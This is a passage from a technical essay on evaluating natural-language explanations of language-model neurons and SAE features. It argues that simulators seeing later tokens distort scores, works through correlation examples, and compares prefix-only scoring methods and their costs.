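The instruction takes no extra work and leaves all the excerpts intact. It should work best when the explainer uses later words by accident, since a capable explainer that checks word order can see that "September" comes too late to explain a peak on "Submissions". Read literally, though, the instruction is slightly wrong, because a neuron's activation also depends on the word it fires on, which is often the most important part of the explanation. The correct wording would be "only on that word and the words before it".

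The rule about later words also doesn't guarantee compliance. *NeuronScope* follows neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B through its whole pipeline. One of the first drafts describes the neuron as firing "typically before a comment" in computer code. A second prompt, which splits drafts into single claims and forbids changes to their meaning, turns this into "appears before a comment in programming snippets". The prompts for splitting and for the final rewriting don't repeat the rule about later words. The final list describes the neuron as firing on the first character of a new line that begins a comment. That character is enough to identify the comment if it is "#", but if it is a space, whether a comment follows still depends on right context.

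The same list includes "unusual positioning or absence of content within {{}} delimiters". The pipeline puts double braces around active tokens, so the explainer probably treated the highlighting as part of the code. An explainer that makes this mistake may also overlook a sentence about word order.

A subtler failure is an explanation that follows the rule only in its wording. *NeuronScope* includes a description, made with the method of Choi and colleagues, of a neuron that fires on American university towns such as Corvallis and Rolla. According to the description, clues such as a university or a state abbreviation ("OR" or "MO", for example) often precede the town. But the abbreviation normally comes after the town, as in "Corvallis, OR". The explainer seems to have taken a clue from the right context and described it as coming first, though this can't be confirmed without the excerpts.

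That description suggests that *NeuronScope* may have taken the instruction from Choi and colleagues, since their method also produces explanations that mention what precedes a token. Both pipelines use the double braces and score candidates with a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This evidence is circumstantial, and *NeuronScope* could have added the instruction independently.

*NeuronScope* doesn't measure the instruction's effect. It mainly compares versions with and without the final rewriting step, and both begin with the same prompt. The rewriting step raises scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. Because it keeps whichever candidate scores highest, it might remove some false claims about later words, but the comparison wasn't designed to show this.

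### Cutting excerpts at the activating token

Cutting each excerpt after the activating token is more reliable, because the explainer can't use text it isn't given. Unlike the same cut in fuzzing, this reveals nothing new, since the explainer's input already shows where the neuron is active.

Cutting the tokens after the peak also makes room for more of the text before it. A 17-token window centred on the peak includes eight earlier tokens, while one of the same length that ends at the peak includes sixteen. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) measures how a neuron's activation on one token changes as earlier tokens are removed, averaged over 100 neurons in each layer. The averages change more gradually in later layers, which means that those neurons typically need a longer context. One neuron's activation jumps whenever the fragment "idae", as in the scientific name "Gekkonidae", appears earlier in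 the text, at varying distances. A centred window could leave out "idae" and include later tokens that have no effect.

The most serious argument against cutting the right context is that it contains evidence about what the neuron ignores. When OpenAI's list shows a 10 on "missions" and a 0 on "September", the explainer can infer from the 0 that this isn't a month neuron. Cutting removes that evidence. Adding excerpts on which the neuron does not activate could replace it, but would use up some of the space saved.

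An excerpt can also have several active tokens. Cutting it after the first one removes the others, while cutting it after the last leaves right context for all the earlier ones. Giving the explainer a separate copy that ends at each active token solves this, but $k$ active tokens require $k$ prefixes, which mostly repeat the same text. It may be enough to cut after the strongest peak and lose any weaker ones that follow.

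Cutting an excerpt can also split a word. If "Shooting" is tokenized as "Sho" and "oting", the explainer would get an excerpt ending in "Sho". This is awkward to read, but the neuron's activation on "Sho" was also computed without the rest of the word. An explainer that can't tell whether the word is "Shooting" or "Shopping" has good reason to write "words beginning with 'Sho'".

For next-token neurons, cutting off the later tokens removes the best clue. An explainer with enough prefixes could perhaps infer that "an" was likely after each of them, but that is harder than seeing "an" in the text.

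The cut also doesn't help an explainer that overlooks the prefix. The Taiwanese slides show two of GPT-4's failures. It described one neuron as finding "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", but the human answer was that there is a typo earlier in the text, so the decisive evidence was on the left. For another, it proposed numbers, ordinal terms and possessive constructions, but the human answer was a broken pattern.

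Existing comparisons of explainer prompts don't show how much cutting excerpts at the peak would help. Choi and colleagues varied how active tokens were marked and the number of worked examples, and also tried step-by-step reasoning. Extra examples and step-by-step reasoning both lowered the scores, possibly because the candidate explanations became less varied. All of these prompts included the right context, and Chen kept the explainers fixed. A direct test would take the same neurons and excerpts, cut half of the excerpts at the peak, and score both sets of explanations with a prefix-only simulator.

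### Describing triggers and predictions separately

A neuron can also have two descriptions, one of the text that activates it and one of the tokens it makes more likely. For the "an" neuron, the first might be "places where a singular noun beginning with a vowel sound is expected" and the second "raises the probability of 'an'". The description of the activating text has to be true of the prefix, and simulation can score it. The description of the likelier tokens comes from the weights, so it needs no right context.

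If the explainer may describe only what comes before the peak, the "an" neuron could get a vague label or none, although its role is unusually clear. Two descriptions avoid this. They also make mistakes easier to find, because a reader of the single label "the word 'an'" can't tell whether the neuron fires on "an" or just before it.

But writing a second description, of the neuron's effects, doubles the work, and for many neurons that description would be poor. The formula for the change in the logits leaves out all later layers, which is reasonable only near the end of the network. An early neuron mostly affects the output through other neurons, so its list of favoured tokens may be meaningless. Simulation scores also don't measure whether the second description is right, because the simulator predicts activations, not effects. Checking it requires changing the neuron's activation and observing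 what the model predicts.

Several pipelines already give the explainer information about a feature's effect on the model's output. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, which tries to replicate a method used at Anthropic, shows the explainer the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* is OpenAI's prompt with a similar list added in May 2025. EleutherAI also has its explainer list boosted tokens. Each pipeline still produces a single explanation, so one phrase has to cover both what activates the feature and what the feature promotes.

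### Neuronpedia's list of following tokens

One of Neuronpedia's prompts draws the explainer's attention to the right context, the opposite of what *NeuronScope*'s does. Besides the top excerpts, the most active tokens and the ten favoured output tokens, it supplies a separate list of the token immediately after each peak. This list makes sense for a next-token neuron. If "an" appeared six times in that list and was also among the favoured output tokens, the explainer would have strong grounds for calling it an "an" neuron.

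The explainer may conclude that a feature predicts the next token whenever it gets a list of the tokens after the feature's peaks, since every token except the last in a text has another one after it. The stored reasoning for one feature on Neuronpedia shows how this can happen. The feature's peaks were on "itt", "of", "to", "Q", "Sho" and "Pak", and the tokens after them were "in", "EGF", "study", ":", "oting" and "Tong". The two lists match in order, so "itt" and "in" come from "melittin", "to" and "study" from "aimed to study", and "Sho" and "oting" from "Shooting". The explainer got several pairs wrong. It linked "to" with ":" and "oting", and at one point it placed "itt" in "Acinetobacter", which doesn't contain that sequence of letters.

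The explainer then proposed that the feature finds the beginnings of names and phrases and predicts how they continue. The favoured output tokens don't support this. They include "ekeeping", "spotless" and fragments of Spanish, Japanese and Hindi words, but none of the six tokens that followed. The explainer described the output tokens as diverse, but it kept the idea of prediction and concluded that the feature must be "more structural".

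The explainer also missed that three of the six peaks, "Q", "Sho" and "Pak", are the first tokens of their excerpts, so the feature may have more to do with position than with content. Chen points out that an SAE trained with a beginning-of-text marker can treat the first real token as an outlier if someone leaves the marker out. It is unclear whether that happened here, but it would be worth checking before looking for a pattern in the tokens that follow.

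A sensible rule would be to accept a next-token explanation only if the following tokens match the output tokens the neuron favours. The following tokens come from the text, while the favoured output tokens are computed from the weights, so a coincidence in the excerpts is unlikely to produce the same word in both.

Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* leaves out the output tokens and requires very short labels. For a feature whose top excerpt begins "Brooks Kubik is the", the stored label is "Bro", presumably the token on which the feature fires. An explainer allowed a longer label might have written "people named Brooks". Such a short label has little room for claims about surrounding words, whether false ones about later words or true ones about earlier words, such as the "don't" before "stop".

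## When later tokens raise a score and when they lower it

Letting a simulator see later tokens can raise or lower the score, depending on the explanation, how literally the simulator applies it, and how much earlier text the window leaves out. The worked examples below are invented to show why a score would change, and they don't measure how far real scores move.

### What a perfect simulator would gain

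Imagine a simulator that knows the neuron's function $f$ exactly and has the complete prefix. It can compute every activation, so later tokens can't improve its predictions. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(a_t;\, x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t}) = 0.$$

The left side measures how much the right context tells you about the activation if you already have the prefix.

Real simulators have an explanation instead of $f$, and often a window instead of the complete prefix. Write $S$ for whatever text a simulator has when it makes a prediction. The best it could do is to predict the neuron's average activation over all the cases in which it would have the same $S$. The correlation of that prediction with the true activations is

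$$r_{\max}(S) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[a \mid S]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}}.$$

No simulator limited to $S$ can score higher than this. (The 0.288 that Chen calculated for predictors given each sequence's mean activation comes from the same formula, with $S$ identifying only the sequence a token belongs to.) Adding text to $S$ never lowers the limit. If $S$ contains the complete prefix, the limit is already 1 and right context can't raise it. If the window cuts off part of the prefix, the limit can be below 1, and right context may raise it.

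Later tokens would never hurt an ideal simulator. They hurt real ones because a language model tends to apply the explanation to the whole text, including tokens that could not have affected the neuron's activation. They can also help a real simulator that has the complete prefix, because it usually scores far below the best possible score, and a later word may indicate where to apply a vague or wrong explanation.

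The right context should hardly matter for neurons that fire on particular tokens regardless of context, because if the explanation names the correct tokens, the simulator can predict the activation from the scored token alone. EleutherAI looked for SAE features of this kind by placing an activating token among 19 random ones and checking whether the feature still fired. In a sample of 1,000 features from GPT-2's odd-numbered layers, a substantial share of those in the earlier layers still fired.

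The argument also applies only to predictions about single tokens. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their predictions as token-level, but in the simulation prompt they print, they ask for one number per text. If the scorer rates whole texts, later tokens are fair evidence, as they are in detection.

### A wrong explanation that scores well

Suppose a neuron fires on verbs that often take "from", such as "escaped" and "borrowed". It is active on 8 of 100 tokens of test text. In the excerpts shown to the explainer, "from" usually came next, so the explainer wrote "words followed by 'from'".

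The word "from" occurs six times in the test text. Five times it follows a verb on which the neuron is active, and once it follows "letter", on which the neuron is inactive. The other three active tokens are verbs followed by other words, as in "escaped through a window".

To keep the arithmetic simple, let every activation and every prediction be 0 or 1. With $N$ tokens, of which the neuron is active on $A$, the simulator marks $M$, and $H$ are both active and marked, the Pearson correlation becomes

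$$r = \frac{NH - AM}{\sqrt{A(N-A)\,M(N-M)}}.$$

A full-context simulator finds each "from" and marks the word before it. That gives 6 marks and 5 hits:

$$r = \frac{100 \cdot 5 - 8 \cdot 6}{\sqrt{8 \cdot 92 \cdot 6 \cdot 94}} = \frac{452}{644.3} = 0.70.$$

A prefix-only simulator has to guess where "from" is about to appear. Say it marks 8 tokens and hits 3:

$$r = \frac{100 \cdot 3 - 8 \cdot 8}{\sqrt{8 \cdot 92 \cdot 8 \cdot 92}} = \frac{236}{736} = 0.32.$$

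The explanation and the neuron are the same in both cases. The extra 0.38 comes from using the next word, which the neuron can't do. The next word helps because "escaped" both activates the neuron and makes "from" likely, so the activation and "from" usually occur together. Bills and colleagues warn that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unusual text because they only describe a correlation. In this case, the correlation is with a word outside the neuron's input.

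The wrong explanation's gain depends on the test text. If "from" also followed "letter" or a similar noun in six more places, the full-context simulator would mark 12 tokens, still only 5 of them correctly, and score 0.46. Top-activating excerpts probably contain few such cases, because pipelines select them for the verbs the neuron fires on.

Explainers do produce explanations of this kind. For the neuron that fires partway through famous titles, the explainer's reasoning on Neuronpedia includes the candidates "sequence of title start and next word" and "title beginnings and following words".

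The leak can also raise the score of a true explanation, particularly for next-token neurons and features. EleutherAI describes a feature in the small model Pythia that fires on unrelated function words and punctuation marks and makes words like "she" and "her" more likely. Its true explanation is "this feature promotes gendered pronouns". To score it fairly, the scorer has the hard task of judging from the earlier tokens whether Pythia would promote such a pronoun. With the later text, it can check whether "she" comes next. A large gain from right context is therefore a reason to examine an explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong.

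Researchers can also test an explanation without a simulator. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation and put each one in a sentence. They then ran the subject model on the sentences to see whether the neuron fired. For "words followed by 'from'", the list might well include "a letter from home". The neuron would not fire on "letter", which would lower the explanation's score.

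They did this for 300 of the neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's release. On average, the neuron fired on only 64% of the phrases its explanation covered. The simulator behind those scores was prefix-only, so right-context leakage can't be why the high scores were misleading.

### Predicting too early

Now take a neuron that fires only on "York" in "New York", with the explanation "the name 'New York'". The name occurs once in 20 tokens of text. A full-context simulator may well mark both words, since both belong to the name. Then $N = 20$, $A = 1$, $M = 2$ and $H = 1$, and

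$$r = \frac{20 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 2}{\sqrt{1 \cdot 19 \cdot 2 \cdot 18}} = \frac{18}{26.2} = 0.69.$$

A simulator that marks only "York" has one mark and one hit:

$$r = \frac{20 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{1 \cdot 19 \cdot 1 \cdot 19}} = \frac{19}{19} = 1.$$

At "New", neither the neuron nor a prefix-only simulator has access to the next word, which could be "Orleans" or "shoes", so the simulator has little reason to predict a high value there. It might predict a low but nonzero value because "York" is a fairly likely continuation, but this lowers the score only slightly. A prediction of 2 out of 10 at "New" and 10 at "York" still scores 0.98.

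The explanation shouldn't have to specify which of the two words the neuron fires on, because that follows from the causal mask, which applies to every neuron in the model. The prefix-only simulator gets the right answer without this detail. The full-context simulator would also score 1 if the explanation were "'York' when it follows 'New'", so you could argue that the vaguer wording deserves its lower score. But a capable full-context simulator might infer the missing detail, especially if its instructions state that activations can't depend on later words.

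Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the neuron's highest activation on any token of a phrase. The neuron then counts as active on "New York" even though its activation on "New" is zero. The drawback is that their test can't be used to identify which word the neuron fires on.

### Words that later text disambiguates

In the "New York" example, more precise wording would fix the problem. The problem is harder to fix when the meaning of a word depends on a later one.

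Suppose a neuron responds to financial institutions, and the test text is five separate sentences of ten tokens, each beginning "The bank". Three go on to mention loans or opening hours. The other two continue "was steep and muddy". All five have the same tokens up to and including "bank", so the neuron's activation there must be the same. Say it is 1 at "bank" and 0 on every other token.

A full-context simulator with the explanation "financial institutions" marks "bank" in the three sentences about money and leaves the two riverbanks at 0. With $N = 50$, $A = 5$, $M = 3$ and $H = 3$,

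$$r = \frac{50 \cdot 3 - 5 \cdot 3}{\sqrt{5 \cdot 45 \cdot 3 \cdot 47}} = \frac{135}{178.1} = 0.76.$$

A prefix-only simulator can't tell the five sentences apart at "bank". If it assumes the financial meaning, it marks all five and scores 1.

The full-context simulator loses points even though the explanation is reasonable and the simulator interprets every sentence correctly. It had to predict the neuron's activations, and the neuron fired on two riverbanks because nothing in the prefix ruled out the other meaning. The subject model may identify the right meaning at "muddy", but that can only affect activations from "muddy" onwards.

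### Text missing from the start of the window

In the cases so far, the simulator has had the same earlier text as the neuron. This is true of the excerpts used by OpenAI and by Choi and colleagues, because the subject model received only the excerpt, plus a fixed header in Choi and colleagues' case. Other pipelines run the subject model on a longer text and then cut out a window to score. Chen, for example, computed activations on 127-token chunks and scored 64-token windows. A feature's activation can then depend on earlier words that the simulator doesn't have.

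Some neurons respond to general properties of the earlier text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the combined effect of several attention heads in GPT-2 Small as a linear summary of the earlier text. It uses the model's weights and a single sample text to identify first-layer neurons that depend on this summary, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

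Suppose a neuron of this sort fires on "football" only in British documents. Twelve windows of ten tokens each contain "football" once, and four of them come from British documents. In those four documents, British spellings such as "colour" come before the window starts, but "favourite" appears inside the window, after "football".

A prefix-only simulator with the correct explanation can't tell which windows are British. If it marks "football" in all twelve, then $N = 120$, $A = 4$, $M = 12$ and $H = 4$:

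$$r = \frac{120 \cdot 4 - 4 \cdot 12}{\sqrt{4 \cdot 116 \cdot 12 \cdot 108}} = \frac{432}{775.5} = 0.56.$$

A full-context simulator that notices "favourite" marks the right four and scores 1. A prefix-only simulator with the uncropped documents would also score 1.

The right context has raised the score here, and the higher score is fairer because the explanation is correct and the 0.56 reflects the cropping. But in the "from" example, the lower score was fair because the prefix-only simulator already had all the context the neuron had. You can't tell from a rise in the score which of these has happened.

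Later text is an unreliable substitute for the missing earlier text because it helps only when the two agree. In the riverbank sentence, "steep and muddy" leads the simulator to predict that the neuron doesn't activate on "bank". That prediction may be right if the text before the window was about canoeing, but it is wrong if the document began with "The bank", even though the window is identical in both cases.

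Some evidence suggests that short windows lose little for typical features. Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's 17-token snippets, and for the median feature they closely matched the stored values, provided the snippets included the beginning-of-text marker. The stored values presumably came from longer texts, since Neuronpedia centres its snippets on activation peaks it must already have found. If so, the text outside the snippet made little difference to the median feature. But a minority of features could still depend heavily on distant text, and the features tested came from only one of GPT-2 small's 12 layers.

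### Choosing between explanations

A leak can change which explanation scores highest because its effect depends on the explanation's wording. It raises the score of "words followed by 'from'" and lowers the score of "the name 'New York'". It doesn't affect the score of an explanation that the simulator applies the same way with or without later text.

Each of those two neurons now gets a second candidate explanation. The verb neuron's is "verbs of leaving or taking", which is imperfect but describes the right sort of word. Suppose the simulator marks 8 tokens, 5 of them correctly, under either protocol. The other neuron's second candidate is "the word 'York'", and the test text is now 40 tokens with "New York" twice and "Duke of York" once. This candidate is too broad, because the neuron does not fire on "Duke of York".

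| Neuron | Explanation | Prefix-only score | Full-context score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs that often take "from" | "words followed by 'from'" | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Verbs that often take "from" | "verbs of leaving or taking" | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| "York" in "New York" | "the name 'New York'" | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| "York" in "New York" | "the word 'York'" | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The better explanation scores higher for both neurons with the prefix-only simulator, but the worse one scores higher for both with the full-context simulator. The average top score falls by only 0.04, from (0.59 + 1.00) / 2 to (0.70 + 0.81) / 2, so someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the leak was harmless.

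In general, let $s_i$ be a candidate's prefix-only score and $\delta_i$ the amount that right context adds to it, which can be negative. Candidate $j$ overtakes a better candidate $i$ when

$$\delta_j - \delta_i > s_i - s_j.$$

A leak is therefore most likely to change which description ranks first when the top scores are close. For Choi and colleagues' word-fragment neuron, the best description scored 0.86 and the runner-up 0.28, so a leak would have had to close a gap of 0.58 to change the result.

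With more candidates, the gap should usually be smaller, and Choi and colleagues' results suggest how quickly it shrinks. Let $B_k$ be the average score of the best of $k$ candidates and $G_k$ the average gap between the best and the runner-up. If you delete one of the $k$ at random, the best score changes only when you happen to delete the winner. That has a probability of $1/k$ and costs the gap, so

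$$B_k - B_{k-1} = \frac{G_k}{k}.$$

Choi and colleagues found that the average best score follows a power law in $k$ with an upper limit, or $B_k \approx c - d\,k^{-\alpha}$. Putting this into the equation gives $G_k \approx \alpha d\,k^{-\alpha}$, so the gap also shrinks as a power of $k$. The differences in $\delta$ have no such reason to shrink, and a larger pool is more likely to include a candidate whose wording happens to suit the leak. Sampling 25 or 50 candidates and keeping the best, as Choi and colleagues do, should thus make a pipeline more sensitive to a leaky simulator. (Their own simulator is probably prefix-only.)

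People could adapt to a leak too. The expert who wrote the human descriptions for Choi and colleagues wrote about three drafts per neuron, and could check each one with the simulator and revise it to raise the score. With a leaky simulator, this process would favor drafts that mention what comes next.

Two explanations can also tie exactly. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scores explanations on five top-activating and five random excerpts. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts does. If no excerpt contains "2001", the wrong explanation scores as well as the right one, and even a very small leak could make one score higher than the other.

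No published experiment has compared the winning explanations with and without right context, but one of Chen's experiments gives an idea of how often the winner changes for other reasons. Chen had Jev score all 105 of Neuronpedia's explanations for 49 features, once on the stored snippets and once on windows from ordinary web text. Jev received the whole text both times. The same explanation won on both sets for 36 of the 49 features.

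The other 13 are weak evidence that the choice of windows matters. When Chen split each set in half, the two halves picked different winners for 25% of features in one set and 31% in the other, about as often as halves from different sets did (29%). Most of these features had only two explanations, and with about ten windows per feature, the scorer couldn't reliably choose between them.

A better test for the leak would be to score the same windows twice, with and without the text after each token, so that differences between windows cancel out. If the winner changed, the cause would be either the right context or randomness in the simulator. Determining which of the two explanations is better would require more windows, or a direct test like that of Huang and colleagues.

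## Scoring with the prefix only

There are three practical ways to withhold right context from a simulator when it makes a prediction. All-at-once simulation is the cheapest for anyone who can run an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public). Token-by-token prompting also works with closed chat models but costs far more. Fine-tuning a simulator is worthwhile only for very large jobs. None of these methods corrects the explanation, which may already contain later words from the explainer's excerpts.

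### Preparing the text

All three start by running the subject model on long pieces of text and storing the neuron's activations. If the subject model or SAE was trained with a beginning-of-text marker, the text must start with one. Chen found that when GPT-2 small runs without the marker, the vector at the first real token becomes 29.4 times as long as the median vector, and that token accounts for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation, which no explanation of a feature's meaning could predict.

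The next step is to cut scoring windows with the activation peak at a random position. On Neuronpedia's centred snippets, a rule that predicts 1 at the middle token and 0 everywhere else scores 0.732 on average without using the explanation. On 64-token windows that Chen cut from ordinary web text with the peak at a random offset, the same rule scores 0.003. Chen got the offsets right on the second attempt, after first drawing each one from whatever range the document allowed, which piled up the peaks at both ends of the window.

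The simulator should also get the earlier text that could affect the neuron, even if that text isn't scored. This text can go above the scored window as ordinary prose because it precedes every token in the window. Pipelines often leave it out to save money. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* computes activations on 256-token batches but uses 32-token contexts, so as many as 224 earlier tokens can affect a feature without appearing in the prompt. The paper predicts that the pipeline will do badly on features that depend on longer contexts.

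Rerunning the subject model on the short window would also give both models the same text. But the score would then reflect how the neuron behaves on truncated text, and a neuron that depends on distant context might never fire.

### All-at-once simulation with an open model

The procedure for one window is:

1. Write the instructions and a few worked examples from other neurons, with numbers that start partway through the list.
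2. Add the explanation, then the window with one token per line and "unknown" after each token. For a chat model, put this list at the start of the model's own reply, as Chen did.
3. Run the model once on the whole prompt without generating anything.
4. At each slot, read the logits for the numbers 0 to 10 and compute the expected value.

If $z_k$ is the logit for the number $k$ at the slot after token $t$, the prediction is

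$$\hat{a}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{10} e^{z_j}}.$$

This equals the average that OpenAI's program computes from rescaled probabilities, provided the program has all eleven probabilities. The rest of the vocabulary cancels out in the rescaling, so eleven logits per slot are enough.

Many programs return only the most likely tokens at each position, which can make the prediction wrong without producing an error message. In the earlier example, "0" had a probability of 0.04 and "8" and "10" had 0.03 each, which gave a prediction of 5.4. If all three probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the prediction would still be 5.4 as long as the program returned all three tokens. But more likely tokens could push "8" and "10" off the list, and the prediction would drop to 0. If none of the numbers made the list, there would be no prediction at all.

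Chen ran into this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a trial on 100 sequences, 21 failed because the top 20 tokens at one or more slots included no number. Chen therefore used the top 100 for the full run of 11,590 sequences. Of these, 88 still failed, and Chen dropped them instead of filling in zeros. The run took 2 hours and 10 minutes on one H200 GPU, with an average GPU utilisation of 4.6% because the CPU was sorting the long lists of log-probabilities. Chen suggests reading the eleven logits directly.

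On the random-offset windows, this simulator scored 0.194 on average over 49 features. It scored 0.019 when explanations were shuffled between features, so it clearly uses the explanation, but it is still weak. Chen compared it with a rule that always predicts activity at one position in the window, choosing the best position for each feature from the true activations. That rule scored 0.171, and the simulator beat it on only 25 of the 49 features. On the 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, the Llama simulator scored 0.125 and GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). A low score from an 8-billion-parameter simulator may be due more to the simulator than to the explanation.

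Two mistakes are easy to make in the prompt or the program. The first is printing the window as ordinary text above the list, which brings back the leak because every slot then comes after the whole window. The second is reading the numbers from the wrong position. A model's output at one position is its prediction for the next, so the prediction for a slot is the output at the separator just before "unknown", while the output at "unknown" itself is a prediction for the line break.

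Some tokenizers split 10 into "1" and "0", so the probability of "1" at the slot covers both 1 and 10. Using a scale of 0 to 9 avoids this.

### Where prompt log-probabilities are still available

All-at-once simulation needs log-probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, and access to these has become more limited. In 2023, Lee and colleagues wanted to use GPT-4 as the simulator but couldn't get its token probabilities through OpenAI's interface, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, which was new at the time.

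That option is probably no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for three completion models, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002. A later version no longer includes them among upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI is unlikely to release replacements, because in 2023 it labelled its completions interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* also reports that providers of leading closed models don't return log-probabilities for prompts.

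Open-weight models don't have this problem. vLLM, a widely used program for running them, has a setting called `prompt_logprobs` that returns any number of top candidates for each prompt token. Setting it to -1 returns the whole vocabulary, which can be more than 100,000 values per token. A newer setting, `prompt_logprob_token_ids`, returns values only for the tokens you name, which is close to what Chen recommends. `prompt_logprob_start` lets you skip the instructions and worked examples. Anyone who loads the model directly in Python can read the logits without these settings.

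### Token-by-token prompting for closed models

A closed chat model needs a separate prompt for every token, with the text cut off after that token, as in OpenAI's token-by-token simulator. The simulator's prompt also repeats the scored token after the text, which seems useful enough to justify the few extra words. When Chen's questions to Jev, the commercial scorer, identified a token only by its number, the average score fell from 0.502 to 0.341, even though the document showed every token with its number. Repeating the token may help less when the text always ends with it.

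The model's reply is a single number, so only the generated token's log-probabilities are needed. Some interfaces return these even though they return none for the prompt. If the interface returns no log-probabilities, the program has to use the number as written, which loses information when the simulator spreads its probability over several numbers. For example, if the simulator gives 0 a probability of 0.6 and 10 a probability of 0.4, the expected value is 4, but the most likely answer is 0. Such a spread is common when the simulator sees only the prefix, as at "New" when the next word could be "York". Sampling several replies and averaging them recovers some of the lost information, at several times the price.

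The price is already high. A 64-token window needs 64 prompts, and the text in them adds up to

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 64 = \frac{64 \cdot 65}{2} = 2{,}080$$

tokens, compared with 64 for a single pass. Ten windows need 640 prompts and 20,800 text tokens. But the repeated instructions cost much more than the text. In the all-at-once estimate from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features*, the part that every prompt shares comes to about 875 tokens. With the same overhead, the totals for one explanation and ten windows are:

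| Method | Prompts | Text tokens | Repeated instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 10 | 640, plus separators and "unknown"s | 8,750 |
| Token-by-token | 640 | 20,800 | 560,000 |
| Token-by-token, 8 random positions per window | 80 | About 2,600 | 70,000 |

Scoring 25 candidate explanations for a single neuron would take 16,000 prompts.

Published estimates suggest a smaller difference in cost. For 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* estimates $3,600 for all-at-once simulation and $18,700 for token-by-token, about five times as much. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the token-by-token figure is $219,100. But the token-by-token estimates don't fit a separate prompt for each token. They assume 46,700 output tokens per feature for 100 contexts of 32 tokens, or about 15 per scored token, whereas OpenAI's token-by-token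 simulator outputs one. They also assume only 155 input tokens per scored token, too few for the usual instructions and examples. These numbers look more like OpenAI's logprob-free simulator, which leaks right context because its prompt includes the full text before the model copies it out with activations. If the estimates are for that method, a separate prompt for each token would cost considerably more.

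### Scoring fewer positions

The easiest way to reduce the computation is to score only some of the tokens. But neurons are inactive on most tokens, so a small random sample will miss most of the activity. If a window has one active token and you score 8 of its 64 positions at random, you have a one in eight chance of including that token.

Keeping every active token and sampling only the silent ones is more efficient, but the sampled silent tokens then need extra weight. Suppose ten windows contain 10 active tokens and 630 silent ones. A simulator that outputs only yes or no marks 8 of the active tokens and 30 of the silent ones, which gives a score of 0.39. If we keep all 10 active tokens but only 63 of the silent ones, of which the simulator marks 3, scoring takes 73 prompts instead of 640. But the score rises to 0.72 because the sample drops most of the silent tokens that the simulator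 wrongly marked. Counting each sampled silent token ten times in the sums and means brings the score back to 0.39.

The weights remove the bias, but the score is still noisy. If the sample included one wrongly marked token, the weighted score would be 0.59, and if it included five, the score would be 0.31. A sample this small can't distinguish between two similar explanations of one neuron, although averages over many neurons are much steadier. Scoring every candidate explanation on the same positions helps, because some of the sampling error cancels out in the comparison.

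### Reusing the start of the prompt

Many model providers offer prompt caching, which stores the computations for the beginning of a prompt, and charge less when another prompt begins the same way. This suits token-by-token simulation if the question about the token comes after the text, because consecutive prompts then differ only near the end. Ideally, each new prompt adds just one text token and the short question.

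Caching doesn't change the simulator's input, so the method stays prefix-only. But it doesn't reduce the number of requests, and providers limit how many a customer can send per minute. The savings depend on the provider's prices and how long it stores the computations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* counts 83% of its all-at-once input and 91% of its token-by-token input as cacheable, but doesn't calculate the savings.

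Putting all 64 cut texts into one prompt and asking for 64 numbers brings back the leak, because the longer texts contain the right context of the shorter ones. Revealing the text over a conversation, one token per message, keeps the scoring prefix-only. The simulator then also has its own earlier answers in context, which could make it more consistent but could also carry an early mistake forward.

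### Fine-tuning a simulator

Choi and colleagues trained their simulator on fewer than 120,000 sequences over its two stages, a modest amount for an 8-billion-parameter model. Scoring one description for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes 116 GPU-hours. Since they describe positive and negative activations separately and use 25 sequences for each, they score roughly 200,000 sequences per GPU-hour. Chen's prompted simulator processed about 5,300 per GPU-hour on a newer GPU, though most of that gap probably comes from the CPU bottleneck.

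Simulation for their whole database, with 25 candidates per neuron, took 2,891 GPU-hours and cost $5,174, or about one cent per neuron. No closed chat model could do this token by token at a similar price.

Choi and colleagues warn that their trained simulator could learn links between descriptions and activations that no human reader would recognise, and so give high scores to less readable descriptions. As a check, they also scored descriptions with a prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The automated descriptions scored 0.38, compared with 0.61 under the trained simulator, and the human ones scored 0.34, compared with 0.55. Both simulators gave the automated descriptions the higher score, but the absolute scores depend heavily on the simulator.

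Chen trained a small text encoder on Neuronpedia's centred snippets to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on features it hadn't been trained on, and the same model trained with the explanation left blank still scored 0.438. The version with explanations fell to 0.193 on the random-offset windows. Training on windows with random offsets would remove the shortcut of using a token's position, and testing with shuffled explanations would show whether other shortcuts remain. Chen's encoder also has no causal mask, so it is unsuitable for prefix-only scoring whatever data it is trained on.

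Choi and colleagues trained the fine-tuned simulator on Llama neurons, so anyone who wants to use it to score explanations of SAE features or of another subject model's neurons should first check it against a prompted simulator.

### When the two models split text differently

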